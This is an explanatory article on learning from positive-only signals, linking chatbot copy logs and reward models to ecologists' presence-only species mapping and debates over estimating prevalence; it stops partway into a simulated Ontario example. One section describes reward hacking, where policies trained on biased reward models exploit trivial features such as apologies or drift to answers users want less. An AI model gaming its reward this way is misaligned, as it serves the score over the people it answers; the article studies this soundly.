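# Learning what users want from positive-only signals

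## What a log of positive actions does and does not record

Some chatbots log each answer that a user copies as a positive, but the log does not show whether users liked the answers they did not copy. Developers train many systems on similar records, such as heart reactions to messages or films that viewers finished, to try to learn what people want. Ecologists have the same kind of data when they map a species from sightings, with no record of the places where it does not live. In both fields, the lack of a positive record is hard to interpret. People may dislike an item that has none, but they may also have never seen it, or have liked it without acting on it.

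Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and users want 600 of them, meaning those answers do what the users needed. Users copy one in ten of the answers they want and none of the others. The log then records 60 copies and no action for the other 940 answers, even though users wanted 540 (57%) of those 940.

Until April 2, 2026, businesses using GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, could download a similar log of daily usage figures. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for Copilot metrics* documents the format with sample values, in which one chat model has 45 chats, 16 copy events and 12 insertion events. The format has no field for answers that a user read and rejected.

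### Four combinations, one of them visible

A copy enters the log only if the user wants the answer and is also in a position, and in the mood, to copy it. Let x stand for an answer (or, later, a film or a patch of forest). Let w = 1 if the user wants it and w = 0 if not. Let a = 1 if the log would register a positive for x supposing the user wanted it, and a = 0 if it would not. What the log contains is then the product

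y = w · a.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use this same product for copied chatbot answers and sort the answers into the four groups it implies. With the numbers of the example, the groups look like this:

| Group | w | a | y | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants the answer and copies it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| The user wants the answer and does not copy it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 540 |
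| The user does not want the answer, but would have copied a good one | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| The user does not want the answer, and would not have copied a good one either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 360 |

Three of the four rows have y = 0, and nothing in the log distinguishes them. Splitting the 400 unwanted answers into 40 and 360 assumes that the one-in-ten habit applies to them too, but any other split would produce the same log.

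The row with w = 0 and a = 1 is the least intuitive. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) describes a medical case that fits it. Doctors test both ill and healthy patients but may store only the positive results. If they do, a healthy patient who was tested has the same file as one who wasn't.

The product also rules out false positives, since y can be 1 only when w is 1. Wang and colleagues state this assumption and leave misclicks to later work. The assumption is probably slightly too strong for copying in particular, since a programmer might copy a broken answer to show it to a colleague, and the log would then record a positive for an answer nobody wanted.

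Three probabilities do most of the work from here on. The chance that people want x is p(x) = P(w = 1 | x). The recording propensity, e(x) = P(a = 1 | w = 1, x), is the chance that a wanted item leaves a positive record. Prevalence, π = P(w = 1), is the share of all items that people want, here 0.6. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, survey the branch of machine learning that deals with such data and call π the class prior and e(x) the propensity score. Two formulas follow directly from the definitions:

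P(y = 1 | x) = p(x) · e(x)

P(w = 1 | y = 0, x) = p(x) · (1 − e(x)) / (1 − p(x) · e(x))

The top line is the chance of a copy, which is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 in the example. The bottom line is the chance that users wanted a silent answer, which is 0.54 / 0.94, or 57% as before.

So far e(x) has been 0.1 for every answer, so the copy rate has been a tenth of p(x). Bekker and Davis point out that when e(x) is constant, ranking items by their chance of a positive record also ranks them by their chance of being positive. In practice, e(x) varies. Wang and colleagues observe that users copy good answers to factual questions into their documents, but rarely copy anything from an open conversation, however much they enjoyed it.

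Suppose then that 500 of the 1,000 answers are factual and 500 conversational, and that users want 300 of each. They copy 18% of the factual answers they want and 2% of the conversational ones. The log still holds 60 copies, but 54 are of factual answers and 6 are of conversational ones. Anyone who used the copy rate to measure liking would conclude that factual answers are nine times as good, even though users want both kinds equally often. This distortion is called selection bias, and it arises because some items are more likely than others to be seen or recorded.

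### Why a wanted answer leaves no trace

The variable a combines several different events. When the log records no action, what anyone can do about it depends on which of these events was the cause.

Some items never reach the user. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (2015) separates whether a user came across an item from whether the user chose to click on it. If a New Yorker hasn't visited a restaurant in another city, that is poor evidence about the restaurant. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) models a click as the product of exposure and relevance, neither of which the system observes. This is y = w · a with a narrower a, under which a relevant item goes unclicked only if the user wasn't exposed to it. Exposure usually isn't in doubt for the answers in a chatbot log, because each one appeared on somebody's screen. But a model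 trained on the log will also have to score answers that the chatbot could have given and did not.

Other items appear on the screen but go unread. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to track the gaze of paid workers as they read chatbot answers. On average, the workers gave more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest, and one cluster of gaze patterns came from people who barely read the answer. The workers had to grade each answer before asking the next question, so ordinary users, who don't have to grade answers, may well read less.

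A log of positive actions also misses people who read the answer, like it and do nothing. Li and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, used the term "good abandonment" for searches in which the results page itself met the need, so the user had no reason to click. In *Leaving So Soon?*, searchers explained why they had left without clicking. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one case in five was unrelated to satisfaction.

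Chatbot users give even less feedback when the only way to react is to press a rating button. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers using an internal coding assistant. About 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%) had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Nam and colleagues attribute to people's unwillingness to interrupt their work. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which 3.89% contained feedback of any sort. They also point to research on workplaces and other social settings in which people give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefit to exceed the effort. Both figures include complaints, so the rates of positive feedback can be no higher.

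A user may also act without leaving a record. In the usage reports that replaced the older Copilot format, GitHub counts copying code with the Copy button as an acceptance, but not copying the same code with Ctrl+C.

Dislike is the only cause of silence that concerns w, and it can show up in what users write. When Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the tone of the developers' follow-up messages, it rated about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. A log that records only copies omits these complaints.

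### Reward models and policies

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to estimate how much people want that answer. Developers usually build one by training a language model on many labeled answers until its scores predict the labels. If the labels record copies, the model learns to predict y, and with enough data its score approaches p(x) · e(x) rather than p(x), which is what the developers wanted.

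Developers mainly use a reward model to train another model, called the policy. The policy writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. No person needs to look at the answers during this process, so the method is cheap, but nobody corrects bad scores along the way.

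A wrong score does more damage when a policy trains on it than when someone reads it off a chart, because training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, even if the score is wrong. Suppose a chatbot can answer a question with a prose explanation or a block of code. 80% of users want the explanation, and 5% of those copy it, while 50% want the code, and 30% of those copy it. The copy rates are then 4% for prose and 15% for code. A chatbot that gives each half the time has an average copy rate of 9.5%, and 65% of its users get something they want. If it is trained to maximize the copy rate, it will give code every time, which raises the copy rate to 15% but lowers the share of users who get what they want to 50%.

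*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes the general point that maximizing the score can lead the policy to a poor output if that output scores higher than the best one. If the poor output scores below the best one but above the policy's current average, the policy may still stall near it for a while and improve more slowly.

The damage tends to grow with the amount of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which training against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered the scores given by a stronger reward model, which stood in for the truth. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the gap between the two scores in these experiments widened predictably with optimization. A policy can end up exploiting trivial features. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026)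 describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

Selection bias in copy logs harms a policy mainly when e(x) differs between possible answers to the same question, as with the prose and the code, because the policy determines which answer the user gets. The nine-to-one gap between factual and conversational answers does comparatively little harm, since the user picks the question and the policy cannot turn a chat about someone's weekend into a request for facts.

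### Museum records and roadside sightings

Ecologists who map where a species lives seldom have a survey that covers a fair sample of sites and records absences. Phillips, Dudík and colleagues (2009) explain in *Sample selection bias and presence-only distribution models* that most mapping relies on occurrence records from museums and herbaria (collections of preserved plants). These records are called presence-only data because they show where people found a species but not where it was absent.

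Positive-only records can be sparse. In *Poisson Point Process Models Solve the "Pseudo-Absence Problem" for Presence-Only Data*, Warton and Shepherd (2010) use 721 records of a tree, *Angophora costata*, that park rangers near Sydney collected over 35 years. The region covers 86,000 square kilometres, so there is about one record for every 120 square kilometres. Warton and Shepherd note that the points mark where someone reported the tree, and that it grows in other places too.

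In the same notation, x is now a site, w = 1 if the species is present there, and a = 1 if someone would visit, notice it and file a record. Selection bias also occurs here. Phillips and colleagues describe a widespread species that people have recorded only near towns and beside roads. If the roads in that region follow ridges and the towns stand on fertile soil, a model fitted to the sightings will associate the species with ridges and fertile soil because that is where observers went.

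Sightings alone also don't show which conditions were available. Five hundred records from ridges would suggest that a species prefers ridges if the region is mostly valley, but would be expected anyway if the region is nearly all ridge. Ecologists therefore add a background sample, a set of sites drawn from the region to show the available conditions, without knowing whether the species is present at each one. An older name for these sites is "pseudo-absences", which Phillips and colleagues warn gives some modelers the wrong impression, since the species may live at many of them. If a species has a prevalence of 60%, meaning it is present at 60% of all sites, a random background sample of 1,000 sites will include about 600 where it lives.

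A background sample differs from the silences in a log because it can include answers that users copied. In the chatbot example, users want 60% of answers drawn at random from all 1,000, but 57% of the uncopied answers. The gap is small only because copying is rare. If users copied half of the answers they wanted, the share among uncopied answers would fall to 43%, while the background sample would stay at 60%. Bekker and Davis treat the two set-ups separately because a formula derived for one can give wrong numbers in the other.

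### Three ways to treat silence

Anyone who trains a model on positive-only data has three simple choices for handling items with no recorded positive action.

One approach is to count silence as a no by giving every silent answer the label 0. The chatbot example then becomes a training set of 60 yeses and 940 noes. Ecologists do the same when they use pseudo-absences in logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

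Silence can instead count as missing data, so the 940 answers get no label and the model learns only from the 60 copies. Some early mapping programs in ecology took a similar approach. They drew an envelope around the climate and terrain of the recorded sites and ignored conditions in the rest of the region.

The remaining choice is to treat the silences as a mixture of wanted and unwanted items. Positive-unlabeled learning does this by training a classifier from known positives and a pool of unmarked positives and negatives. In the example, each silent answer would count as 0.57 of a yes and 0.43 of a no. Wang and colleagues go further and estimate separate weights for every answer. The log alone is not enough to determine the weights, because 60 copies could come from 600 wanted answers at a copying rate of one in ten or from 120 at one in two.

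## Estimating how common a species is from sightings alone

A count of sightings can't show how common a species is, any more than a count of copies can show how many answers users wanted. But ecologists also have a background sample, and since at least 2006 they have argued about whether the two together are enough to determine prevalence, π. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that the two samples show how much more likely the species is to be at one site than at another, provided that observers were equally likely to record it everywhere. Uneven survey effort breaks that condition and must be corrected for separately.

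### What a classifier of sightings learns

A common approach is to combine the two samples and train a classifier to tell sightings from background sites. Its score for a site estimates the chance that a record with the site's conditions came from the sightings. *Logistic Methods for Resource Selection Functions and Presence-Only Species Distribution Models* (Phillips and Elith, 2011) gives a formula, from earlier work by Phillips and colleagues, that relates this score to p(x), the chance that the species is present.

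Let s be the share of sightings in the training set, and let f(x) be how common conditions x are in the region.

1. Background sites are a random draw from the region, so they have conditions x with frequency f(x).
2. Sightings come only from sites where the species is present. Among them, conditions x have frequency f(x) · p(x) / π, where dividing by π makes the frequencies add up to one.
3. In the mixed training set, sightings with conditions x make up a share s · f(x) · p(x) / π of all records, and background sites with those conditions make up (1 − s) · f(x).
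4. The chance that a record with conditions x is a sighting is the sightings' share divided by the sum of the two shares. The f(x) cancels, which leaves

P(sighting | x) = 1 / (1 + r/p(x)), where r = π(1 − s)/s.

The recording propensity e(x) doesn't appear because step 2 treats it as the same at every site. Observers who record the tree at 1% of the sites where it grows collect fewer sightings than observers who record it at half of them, but the proportions of ridges and valleys among the sightings are the same. This is convenient for mapping, but it means the number of sightings gives no information about π unless e is known.

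If a species is present at 30% of sites and the training set has three sightings for every background site, r is 0.3 × 0.25/0.75, or 0.1. More background sites per sighting make r larger. The table shows how the score depends on p(x) for three values of r.

| p(x) | Score at r = 0.1 | Score at r = 1 | Score at r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.048 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.083 |

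In every column the score rises with p(x), so the classifier ranks sites correctly, but its scores are not proportional to p(x). The species is 4.5 times as likely to be at a site with p = 0.9 as at one with p = 0.2, yet at r = 0.1 the score is only 1.35 times as high. At r = 10 it is 4.2 times as high, so a large background sample removes most of the distortion. Phillips and Elith point out that a correct ranking is enough for some uses, such as dividing a map into suitable and unsuitable land.

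Solving the formula for p(x) gives p(x) = r × score/(1 − score), where score/(1 − score) is the odds that a record is a sighting. At r = 0.1, the odds for the three sites in the table are 2, 5 and 9, which are ten times their probabilities. The odds are therefore proportional to p(x), even though the scores are not. To get p(x), an ecologist has to multiply the odds by r. The share s can be found by counting the records in the training set, but r also depends on π, which can't be found that way.

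### Why prevalence drops out

Suppose that under every condition, a second species is half as likely to be present as the first. Its curve is p(x)/2 and its prevalence is π/2. The frequency of conditions x among its sightings is f(x) · (p(x)/2) / (π/2), which is the same as for the first species because the halves cancel. The background sample is also the same, because it describes the region, not the species. Both samples would therefore look the same for the two species, however large they were.

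Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. Ward and colleagues proved in 2009 that prevalence isn't identifiable from sightings and background unless the ecologist knows something about the form of p(x). The data do set an upper limit, because the curve can't be scaled up past the point where its peak reaches a probability of 1. If the best site in a region is four times as likely to hold the species as the average site, prevalence can be at most 25%, and any lower value fits the data equally well.

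Ward and colleagues therefore asked the ecologist to supply π from a small survey or some other source. Their method uses expectation-maximization, a general procedure for missing data, to handle the unknown true status of the background sites. The program starts with an estimated chance of presence for each background site, which can be π for all of them. It then fits a logistic regression in which each sighting counts as a presence, and each background site counts partly as a presence and partly as an absence, in proportion to its estimated chance. The fitted curve gives better estimates, and the program repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

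The supplied π matters because such a training set has too many presences. With 1,000 sightings, 1,000 background sites and a prevalence of 0.3, about 300 of the background sites have the species, so the training set contains 1,300 presences and 700 absences. A random sample of the region would have 300 presences for every 700 absences. The fitted odds of presence are therefore too high by a factor of 1,300/300, or about 4.3, and the program uses π to correct for this. If the ecologist had set π to 0.1, the correction factor would be 11, and the estimated probabilities would be much lower.

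Phillips and Elith get nearly the same estimates without the repeated fitting. If p(x) follows a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve used in logistic regression, the classifier's score follows another S-shaped curve that levels off at 1/(1 + r) instead of 1. Once π is supplied, this limit is known, and standard software can fit the curve. They compared methods on four artificial species, using 200 sightings and 600 background sites for each. For a species whose probability of presence ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1, the typical error was about 0.05 for both methods. It rose to about 0.07 when they supplied a prevalence 10% too high or too low.

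A bad enough guess at the prevalence π can distort the ranking of sites as well as the scale of the estimates. Wang and Stone (2018), in *Understanding the connections between species distribution models*, found that when they supplied a prevalence that was far too high, logistic curves leveled off near 1 and no longer ranked the best sites correctly. An ecologist who only needs a ranking may be better off not guessing π at all.

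### Reading prevalence from the shape of a curve

Lele and Keim (2006), in *Weighted Distributions and Estimation of Resource Selection Probability Functions*, argued that ecologists could often estimate the absolute probability that an animal uses a site without surveying where it is absent. If an animal is five times as likely to use one site as another, the probabilities may be 0.5 and 0.1 or 0.005 and 0.001. Their motive was that a wildlife manager would want to know which, especially in heavily altered country, where even the best remaining habitat may be poor.

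Their method requires the ecologist to choose a family of curves in advance, usually the logistic family. In this family, the logit of p, ln(p/(1 − p)), is a straight line in x. A program then searches the family for the curve that makes the observed sightings most probable. Each sighting contributes p(x)/π to that calculation, where π is estimated by averaging p(x) over the background sites.

Halving a curve leaves p(x)/π unchanged, so the method can work only if no two curves in the family are multiples of each other. This rules out exponential curves, since half of one is another, but not logistic curves, since half of one levels off at 0.5 rather than 1 and so isn't logistic. Lele and Keim also rule out models in which every variable is a category, such as forest or grassland, because each category can have any probability, which leaves their overall scale undetermined.

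The information about π comes from how the curve bends. On a logistic curve with slope β, p rises with x at a relative rate of β(1 − p), which is close to β when p is small and falls as p nears 1. Ecologists can estimate this rate from sightings and background because it depends only on ratios of p at different values of x. If the rate is half of β at some x, then p must be 0.5 there. This inference holds only if the curve bends because p is approaching 1, which the logistic form assumes.

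When the assumption is true, the method works as Lele and Keim said it would. They simulated animals that followed a logistic curve, threw away the unused sites and tried to recover the curve's three parameters. With 2,000 simulated sites, the average estimate of the intercept was 2.48, against a true value of 2.43. But without the unused sites, the estimates varied about four times as much from one simulation to the next as they did with the full data.

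Lele and Keim also applied the method to 6,337 GPS positions from ten mountain goats in British Columbia. The goats preferred warm slopes close to steep ground where they could escape predators, and a logistic curve fitted the positions better than an exponential one. Lele and Keim took this as support for a model that provides absolute probabilities. However, the comparison supports only the shape of the curve, because a logistic curve at half the height would have fitted the positions just as well.

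Royle, Chandler and colleagues (2012) brought the idea to a wider audience in *Likelihood analysis of species occurrence probability from presence-only data*. They stated that the probability of occurrence is identifiable if the sightings are a random sample and the chance of detection is constant, and they released a free program, maxlike, to estimate it. They criticized the use of Maxent, a program that many ecologists use to map species from presence-only data, which returns an index of how suitable each site is. They argued that ecologists had settled for an index only because they believed the actual probability could not be estimated.

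For a test, Royle and colleagues needed a species with known absences. They used the Carolina wren, a songbird that volunteers had looked for on 2,222 routes of the North American Breeding Bird Survey in 2006 (Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2013). They fitted an ordinary logistic regression to the full survey, including absences, and found that Maxent's predictions were far below the regression's and depended heavily on a prevalence value that the user has to set and Maxent doesn't estimate.

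They had reason to worry about how people read the index. *Presence-only modeling using MAXENT* (2013), by Yackulic, Chandler, Royle and colleagues, reviewed published Maxent studies and found that 54% wrongly interpreted the output as a probability of occurrence. If ecologists are going to read the output as probabilities anyway, that is one reason to prefer a method that tries to estimate probabilities.

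### Half the curve, the same sightings

Hastie and Fithian objected in 2013 that the method can't recover prevalence if the true curve is a logistic curve multiplied by an unknown constant. For example, suppose a single environmental variable x is spread evenly between −2.5 and 2.5, and logit p = −1 + x. The species is nearly absent at the low end (p = 0.03) and common at the high end (p = 0.82). Its prevalence, the average of p over the range, is about 0.33.

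Halving the curve describes a second species, which is present at 41% of sites at the high end and has a prevalence of about 0.17. Each sighting still contributes the same p(x)/π, so the likelihood of any set of sightings is identical under the two curves. Only the original curve is logistic, so a program that searches the logistic family will settle on it for either species.

An ecologist who studied the rarer species would estimate a prevalence of about 0.33, twice the true value. More sightings would not correct this, because the estimates would only cluster more tightly around 0.33. The data are consistent with any prevalence up to about 0.41, the value at which the top of the curve would reach 1, and the estimate falls at 0.33 within that range because of the assumed form.

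Phillips and Elith had reported a similar failure in 2011. One of their artificial species had probabilities from 0.14 to 0.95, following a curve exactly eight times as high as a logistic curve. With unlimited data, the methods that rely on functional form would have estimated every probability at an eighth of its true value. With 1,000 sightings and 10,000 background sites, their estimates varied greatly among 100 simulations. When Phillips and Elith rescaled the fitted curves to match the truth at one point, the curves were close to the truth everywhere else, which showed that the methods had recovered the relative probabilities but not their scale.

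Another of their species is a bigger problem for the defenders, because it satisfied the assumption. Its curve was exactly logistic, but the species was rare, with probabilities between 0.02 and 0.12. Lele and Keim's method had a typical error of 0.19, which is larger than the highest true probability on the map. Over this range, 1 − p only falls from 0.98 to 0.88, so the curve bends too little to measure from 200 sightings.

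Wang and Stone ran a larger comparison, based on a second paper that Phillips and Elith published in 2013. They simulated eight species, with 2,000 sightings and 20,000 background sites each, and fitted logistic curves without supplying the prevalence. The fit was good for one species, whose true curve was logistic and climbed steeply from near 0 to near 1. Another species had a 30% chance of being present at every site, but the average fitted intercept corresponded to a probability of 97%. When Wang and Stone supplied the true prevalence, the estimates were close to the truth for nearly all the species.

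Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Finite-Sample Equivalence in Statistical Models for Presence-Only Data*, add the objection that a species' "probability of occurrence" depends on the size of the plot. If birds are scattered at random with an average of one for every two square kilometers, the chance of finding at least one is 39% in a square of 1 km by 1 km and 86% in a square of 2 km by 2 km. Sightings don't come with a plot size, so a method that turns them into probabilities without using one would have to give the same answer for both squares. This objection matters less for chatbots, because an answer is a natural unit and the share of users who want it doesn't depend on how someone draws a grid.

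### The defenders' reply

Sólymos and Lele (2015), in *Revisiting resource selection probability functions and single-visit methods*, replied to Hastie and Fithian and to a later critique by Knape and Korner-Nievergelt. The later critique concerned a related method, which uses a single visit to estimate how many animals live at a site and how many of them observers miss. Sólymos and Lele accepted the mathematics, agreeing that the method fails when the logistic curve is halved or otherwise scaled, and said that their single-visit papers should have stated the necessary condition. They disagreed with their critics about how much this matters in practice.

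Sólymos and Lele argue, in part, that every statistical method fails under some conditions that nobody can check. The standard bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, fails when the underlying distribution has heavy enough tails, but people still use it because such cases seem rare. Sólymos and Lele think scaled curves are rare too. They note that their critics offered no mechanism that would produce one, and that ecologists almost never choose one when they model a probability.

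They also showed that the permitted family is broader than the critics' examples suggest. An ecologist can put a polynomial in x inside the logistic formula, which allows curves with several bends that never come near 1. In one simulation with 3,000 sightings and 30,000 background sites, they closely recovered such a curve. They warn that the sample may have to be very large if the curve bends only slightly on a logarithmic scale. This fits the poor results Phillips and Elith got for their rare species.

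Ordinary logistic regression on presences and absences also assumes a logistic curve, but its estimates degrade gradually when the true curve isn't quite logistic, because the absences keep the average about right. With only sightings and background data, the estimate of π depends entirely on the assumed form. Ecologists often use logistic curves because they are convenient to fit, so their popularity is weak evidence about how species are distributed.

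A scaled curve also has plausible causes. Sólymos and Lele suggest a few, such as clerical errors and GPS collars that miss some positions at random. Such random losses would not harm a map made from sightings and background, because a constant e cancels, but a ceiling on presence itself is harmful. For example, a plant that has reached only half of the islands in a chain, for reasons unrelated to climate, will be present at no more than half of the sites with ideal climate. Similarly, a fifth of a chatbot's users might want to talk to a person and be unhappy with any answer. The share of users who want an answer would then level off at 0.8, and a method that assumes a logistic curve would estimate this maximum as 1.

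Sólymos and Lele thought the ceiling was more likely to vary with habitat or survey effort than to stay constant, and they showed that their single-visit method can estimate a varying ceiling if the model includes the right variables. For a constant ceiling, they proposed collecting extra information at some of the sites, such as having trained observers record how far away each bird was. A large gap between the estimates with and without the distances would be a sign that the curve was scaled. In their simulation with a scaling factor of 0.5, the estimate without distances was wrong by almost exactly that factor, while the estimate with them was nearly unbiased.

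The two sides' practical advice is closer than their dispute suggests. Yackulic and colleagues, who included the developers of maxlike, recommend using data with recorded absences whenever possible. Among the critics, Fithian, Elith and colleagues (2014), in *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models*, combine sightings with planned surveys of many species in a single model. However, the listing for the *maxlike0.1-12 package* (2025) still describes its output as estimates of the probability of occurrence. Its manual, *Package {maxlike}*, warns that most presence-only data aren't a random sample and that users should expect bias in that case. This problem is separate from that of the scaled curve.

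The evidence so far favors the critics in the argument about π. A correct functional form would identify π, as the defenders say, but sightings can't distinguish between forms that differ only by a constant multiple, and the ecologist wants to know that multiple.

### Why the mapping methods agree on relative rates

Three popular methods for mapping sightings start from different ideas. A Poisson point process treats sightings as points scattered over a map, whose expected number per square kilometer varies from place to place. Maxent finds the most even spread of the species over the region that still matches the sightings in certain averages, such as mean rainfall. Logistic regression separates sightings from background sites, as in the derivation above.

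Fithian and Hastie show that all three methods estimate the same thing. In the usual point process model, the density of sightings where conditions are x is exp(α + βx). The slope β determines how the density changes with conditions, and α only scales the map so that its total matches the number of sightings. The best-fitting β makes the average conditions under the model equal the average conditions among the sightings. Maxent's solution is also proportional to exp(βx) and must satisfy the same equation, so the two methods give the same β. The point process map is therefore the Maxent map multiplied by the number of sightings. That number mostly reflects how hard people looked, so multiplying by it adds no information about how common the species is.

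A logistic regression of sightings against background models the odds, p(x)/r, as an exponential function of x, so it estimates the same β if the relative rate really is exponential. If it isn't, the estimates can differ, because high scores approach their maximum and the regression is less sensitive to differences among the best sites. Warton and Shepherd showed that this difference disappears as the background sample grows. Fithian and Hastie later got the same result with a background sample of any size by giving each background site a very large weight.

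Wang and Stone extend the comparison to the methods of Lele and Keim, Ward, and Phillips and Elith. All of them use the expression p(x)/π to learn from the sightings, and in the simulations they produced similar relative curves even where their absolute probabilities were far apart. Agreement among these methods is weak evidence that a map is right, because they share the same inputs and much of the same algebra, and unrepresentative sightings would bias them all in the same way.

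### When a correct ranking picks the wrong gamble

A developer could train a reward model in the same way, with copied answers as the sightings and a random sample of all answers as the background. Suppose users want 60% of answers, every wanted answer is equally likely to be copied, and the training set has six copied answers for each background answer. Then r = 0.6/6 = 0.1, and an answer's score is 1/(1 + 0.1/p). This score ranks any two answers correctly, which would be enough if the policy could always choose among finished answers, because the highest-scoring answer would also be the one the most users want.

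But a policy often has to commit to a kind of answer before the quality of that answer is clear. For example, a chatbot asked to repair a program can give general advice, which half of users want. Or it can start writing a specific repair, which turns out well half the time and badly otherwise. Ninety percent of users want a good repair, and twenty percent want a bad one.

| Choice | Share of users who want the result | Average score at r = 0.1 | Average odds |
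|---|---|---|---|
| General advice | 0.50 | 0.83 | 5.0 |
| Attempted repair | 0.55 | 0.78 | 5.5 |

The repair is the better choice because it satisfies 55% of users on average, but its average score is lower. A good repair scores 0.90 and a bad one 0.67, for an average of 0.78, while general advice scores 0.83. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximize the average score, so the chatbot will learn to give general advice, and 50 fewer of every 1,000 people who ask will get something they want.

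The reversal happens because the score is compressed at the top. Going from the advice to a good repair raises p by 0.4 but the score by only 0.07, while going to a bad repair lowers p by 0.3 and the score by 0.17. A policy trained on such scores will be too cautious and tend to give reliably mediocre answers rather than a mixture of very good and poor ones.

A reward model that didn't distinguish good repairs from bad ones would have prevented the mistake. It would give both the score for p = 0.55, which is 0.85, and the policy would attempt the repair. So when the score isn't proportional to p, making a reward model more accurate about individual answers can make the policy's choice worse.

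One remedy is to use more background answers. In this example, the attempted repair comes out ahead once r exceeds 1.9, which takes a little over three background answers for each copied one. Another is to use the odds as the reward instead of the score. The odds are proportional to p, so their averages put the two choices in the right order, and the developer doesn't need to know π. The logarithm of the odds, which is the raw output of many classifiers, would not work, because the advice gets 1.61 and the repair averages 1.45, and adding background answers lowers both by the same amount.

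The odds also have a weakness, because they magnify small errors in high scores. At r = 0.1, no answer should score above 0.91, where the odds are 10 and p is 1. If the classifier mistakenly gives an unusual answer a score of 0.95, the odds are 19, as if 190% of users wanted it. Training pushes a policy toward such answers. A developer using the odds would probably want to cap them, but choosing the right cap requires knowing r, and therefore π.

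Prevalence also matters when the chatbot has an alternative whose absolute value is known. Suppose it can pass a question to a human expert who satisfies 40% of users. If p for the chatbot's own best answer is 0.5, it should answer, and if p is 0.25, it should pass the question on. If every other answer's p were also halved, the copied answers and background sample would look the same in both cases.

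## Correcting for where observers go: other species' records as background

When survey effort is uneven, a model that compares sightings with a random background sample estimates p(x) · e(x), which partly reflects where people went.

Discarding some of the sightings from heavily visited places is often impractical. Phillips and colleagues point out that ecologists seldom know how heavily people visited each place, and that many species have too few records to spare any. Half of the species in their own data had 57 records or fewer. New surveys can fill some gaps, but a survey of cleared land will find no forest species, even where the climate suits them. Phillips and colleagues proposed leaving the sightings as they are and choosing a background sample with the same selection bias.

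### A bird that only seems to prefer roads

Suppose half of a region lies near roads and half lies far from them, and a bird lives at 40% of the sites in each half. Observers make 90% of their visits near roads, so 90% of sightings are there. A uniform background sample of 1,000 sites has 500 from each half. A model that compares the sightings with this background will estimate that the bird is nine times as common near roads.

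We can replace the uniform sample with 2,000 records of other birds filed by the same observers. If those birds as a group are also equally common in both halves, 1,800 of their records come from roadsides and 200 from inland, and the apparent preference for roadsides disappears.

| | Near roads | Inland | Apparent preference for roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightings of the bird | 90 | 10 | |
| Uniform background sites | 500 | 500 | |
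| Sightings per uniform background site | 0.18 | 0.02 | 9 to 1 |
| Records of other birds | 1,800 | 200 | |
| Sightings per record of another bird | 0.05 | 0.05 | None |

A real preference would still show up after this change. If the bird were twice as common inland as near roads, the same visits would produce 90 roadside sightings and 20 inland ones. That is 0.05 sightings per background record near roads and 0.10 inland, which matches the true two-to-one ratio.

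Ecologists call the records of the other birds a target-group background. Phillips and colleagues recommend building the group from species that people collect or observe with the same methods or equipment, such as all birds or all vascular plants. These records substitute for information about effort, which ecologists would use directly if they had it. For example, if observers had driven along roads, stopped at random and searched within 100 meters, the right background would be a random sample of sites within 100 meters of a road.

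### Why the bias cancels

Phillips and colleagues proved that the method works in general by taking the derivation for a uniform background and restricting every probability to the sites that observers sampled. As before, f(x) is how common conditions x are in the region, and s is the share of sightings in the training set.

1. Observers collect sightings under conditions x in proportion to f(x) · e(x) · p(x).
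2. A background sample with the same bias contains conditions x in proportion to f(x) · e(x).
3. The odds that a record with conditions x is a sighting are proportional to the ratio of these two quantities, which is p(x).

The classifier's score is therefore

P(sighting | x) = 1 / (1 + r′/p(x)), where r′ = π′(1 − s)/s,

and π′ is the species' prevalence among the sampled sites. This is the formula for unbiased data with a different constant, so the scores rank sites correctly, although their absolute scale is still unknown.

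The proof assumes that among sites with the same x, observers are no more likely to visit those where the species is present. It holds if x includes every variable that affects where the species lives, or every variable that affects where observers go. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a pioneer plant that grows on disturbed ground, which is common near roads and towns. If the model has no measure of disturbance, the assumption fails.

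Suppose a plant grows at 60% of roadside sites and 20% of other sites, and that roadsides make up a tenth of both the lowlands and the uplands. It therefore grows at 24% of sites in both. Lowland observers make 90% of their visits at roadsides, while upland observers hike and visit a representative sample of sites. Observers will find the plant at 56% of the lowland sites they visit and 24% of the upland ones. A model given only elevation will estimate that the plant is more than twice as common in the lowlands, even with a perfectly matched background.

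The cancellation also requires at least some survey effort under all conditions. If nobody climbs the highest peaks, both samples lack them, and the model's predictions there are extrapolated from lower elevations. Phillips and colleagues advise strong caution with such predictions.

### A simulated species in Ontario

To show how much harm uneven sampling effort can do, Phillips and colleagues invented a species with a mild preference for middling conditions and placed it on a map of Ontario. They made sampling uniform in the southern quarter of the province and reduced it by some factor in the northern half, with a gradual change in between. The factor ranged from 1, meaning no bias, to 100.

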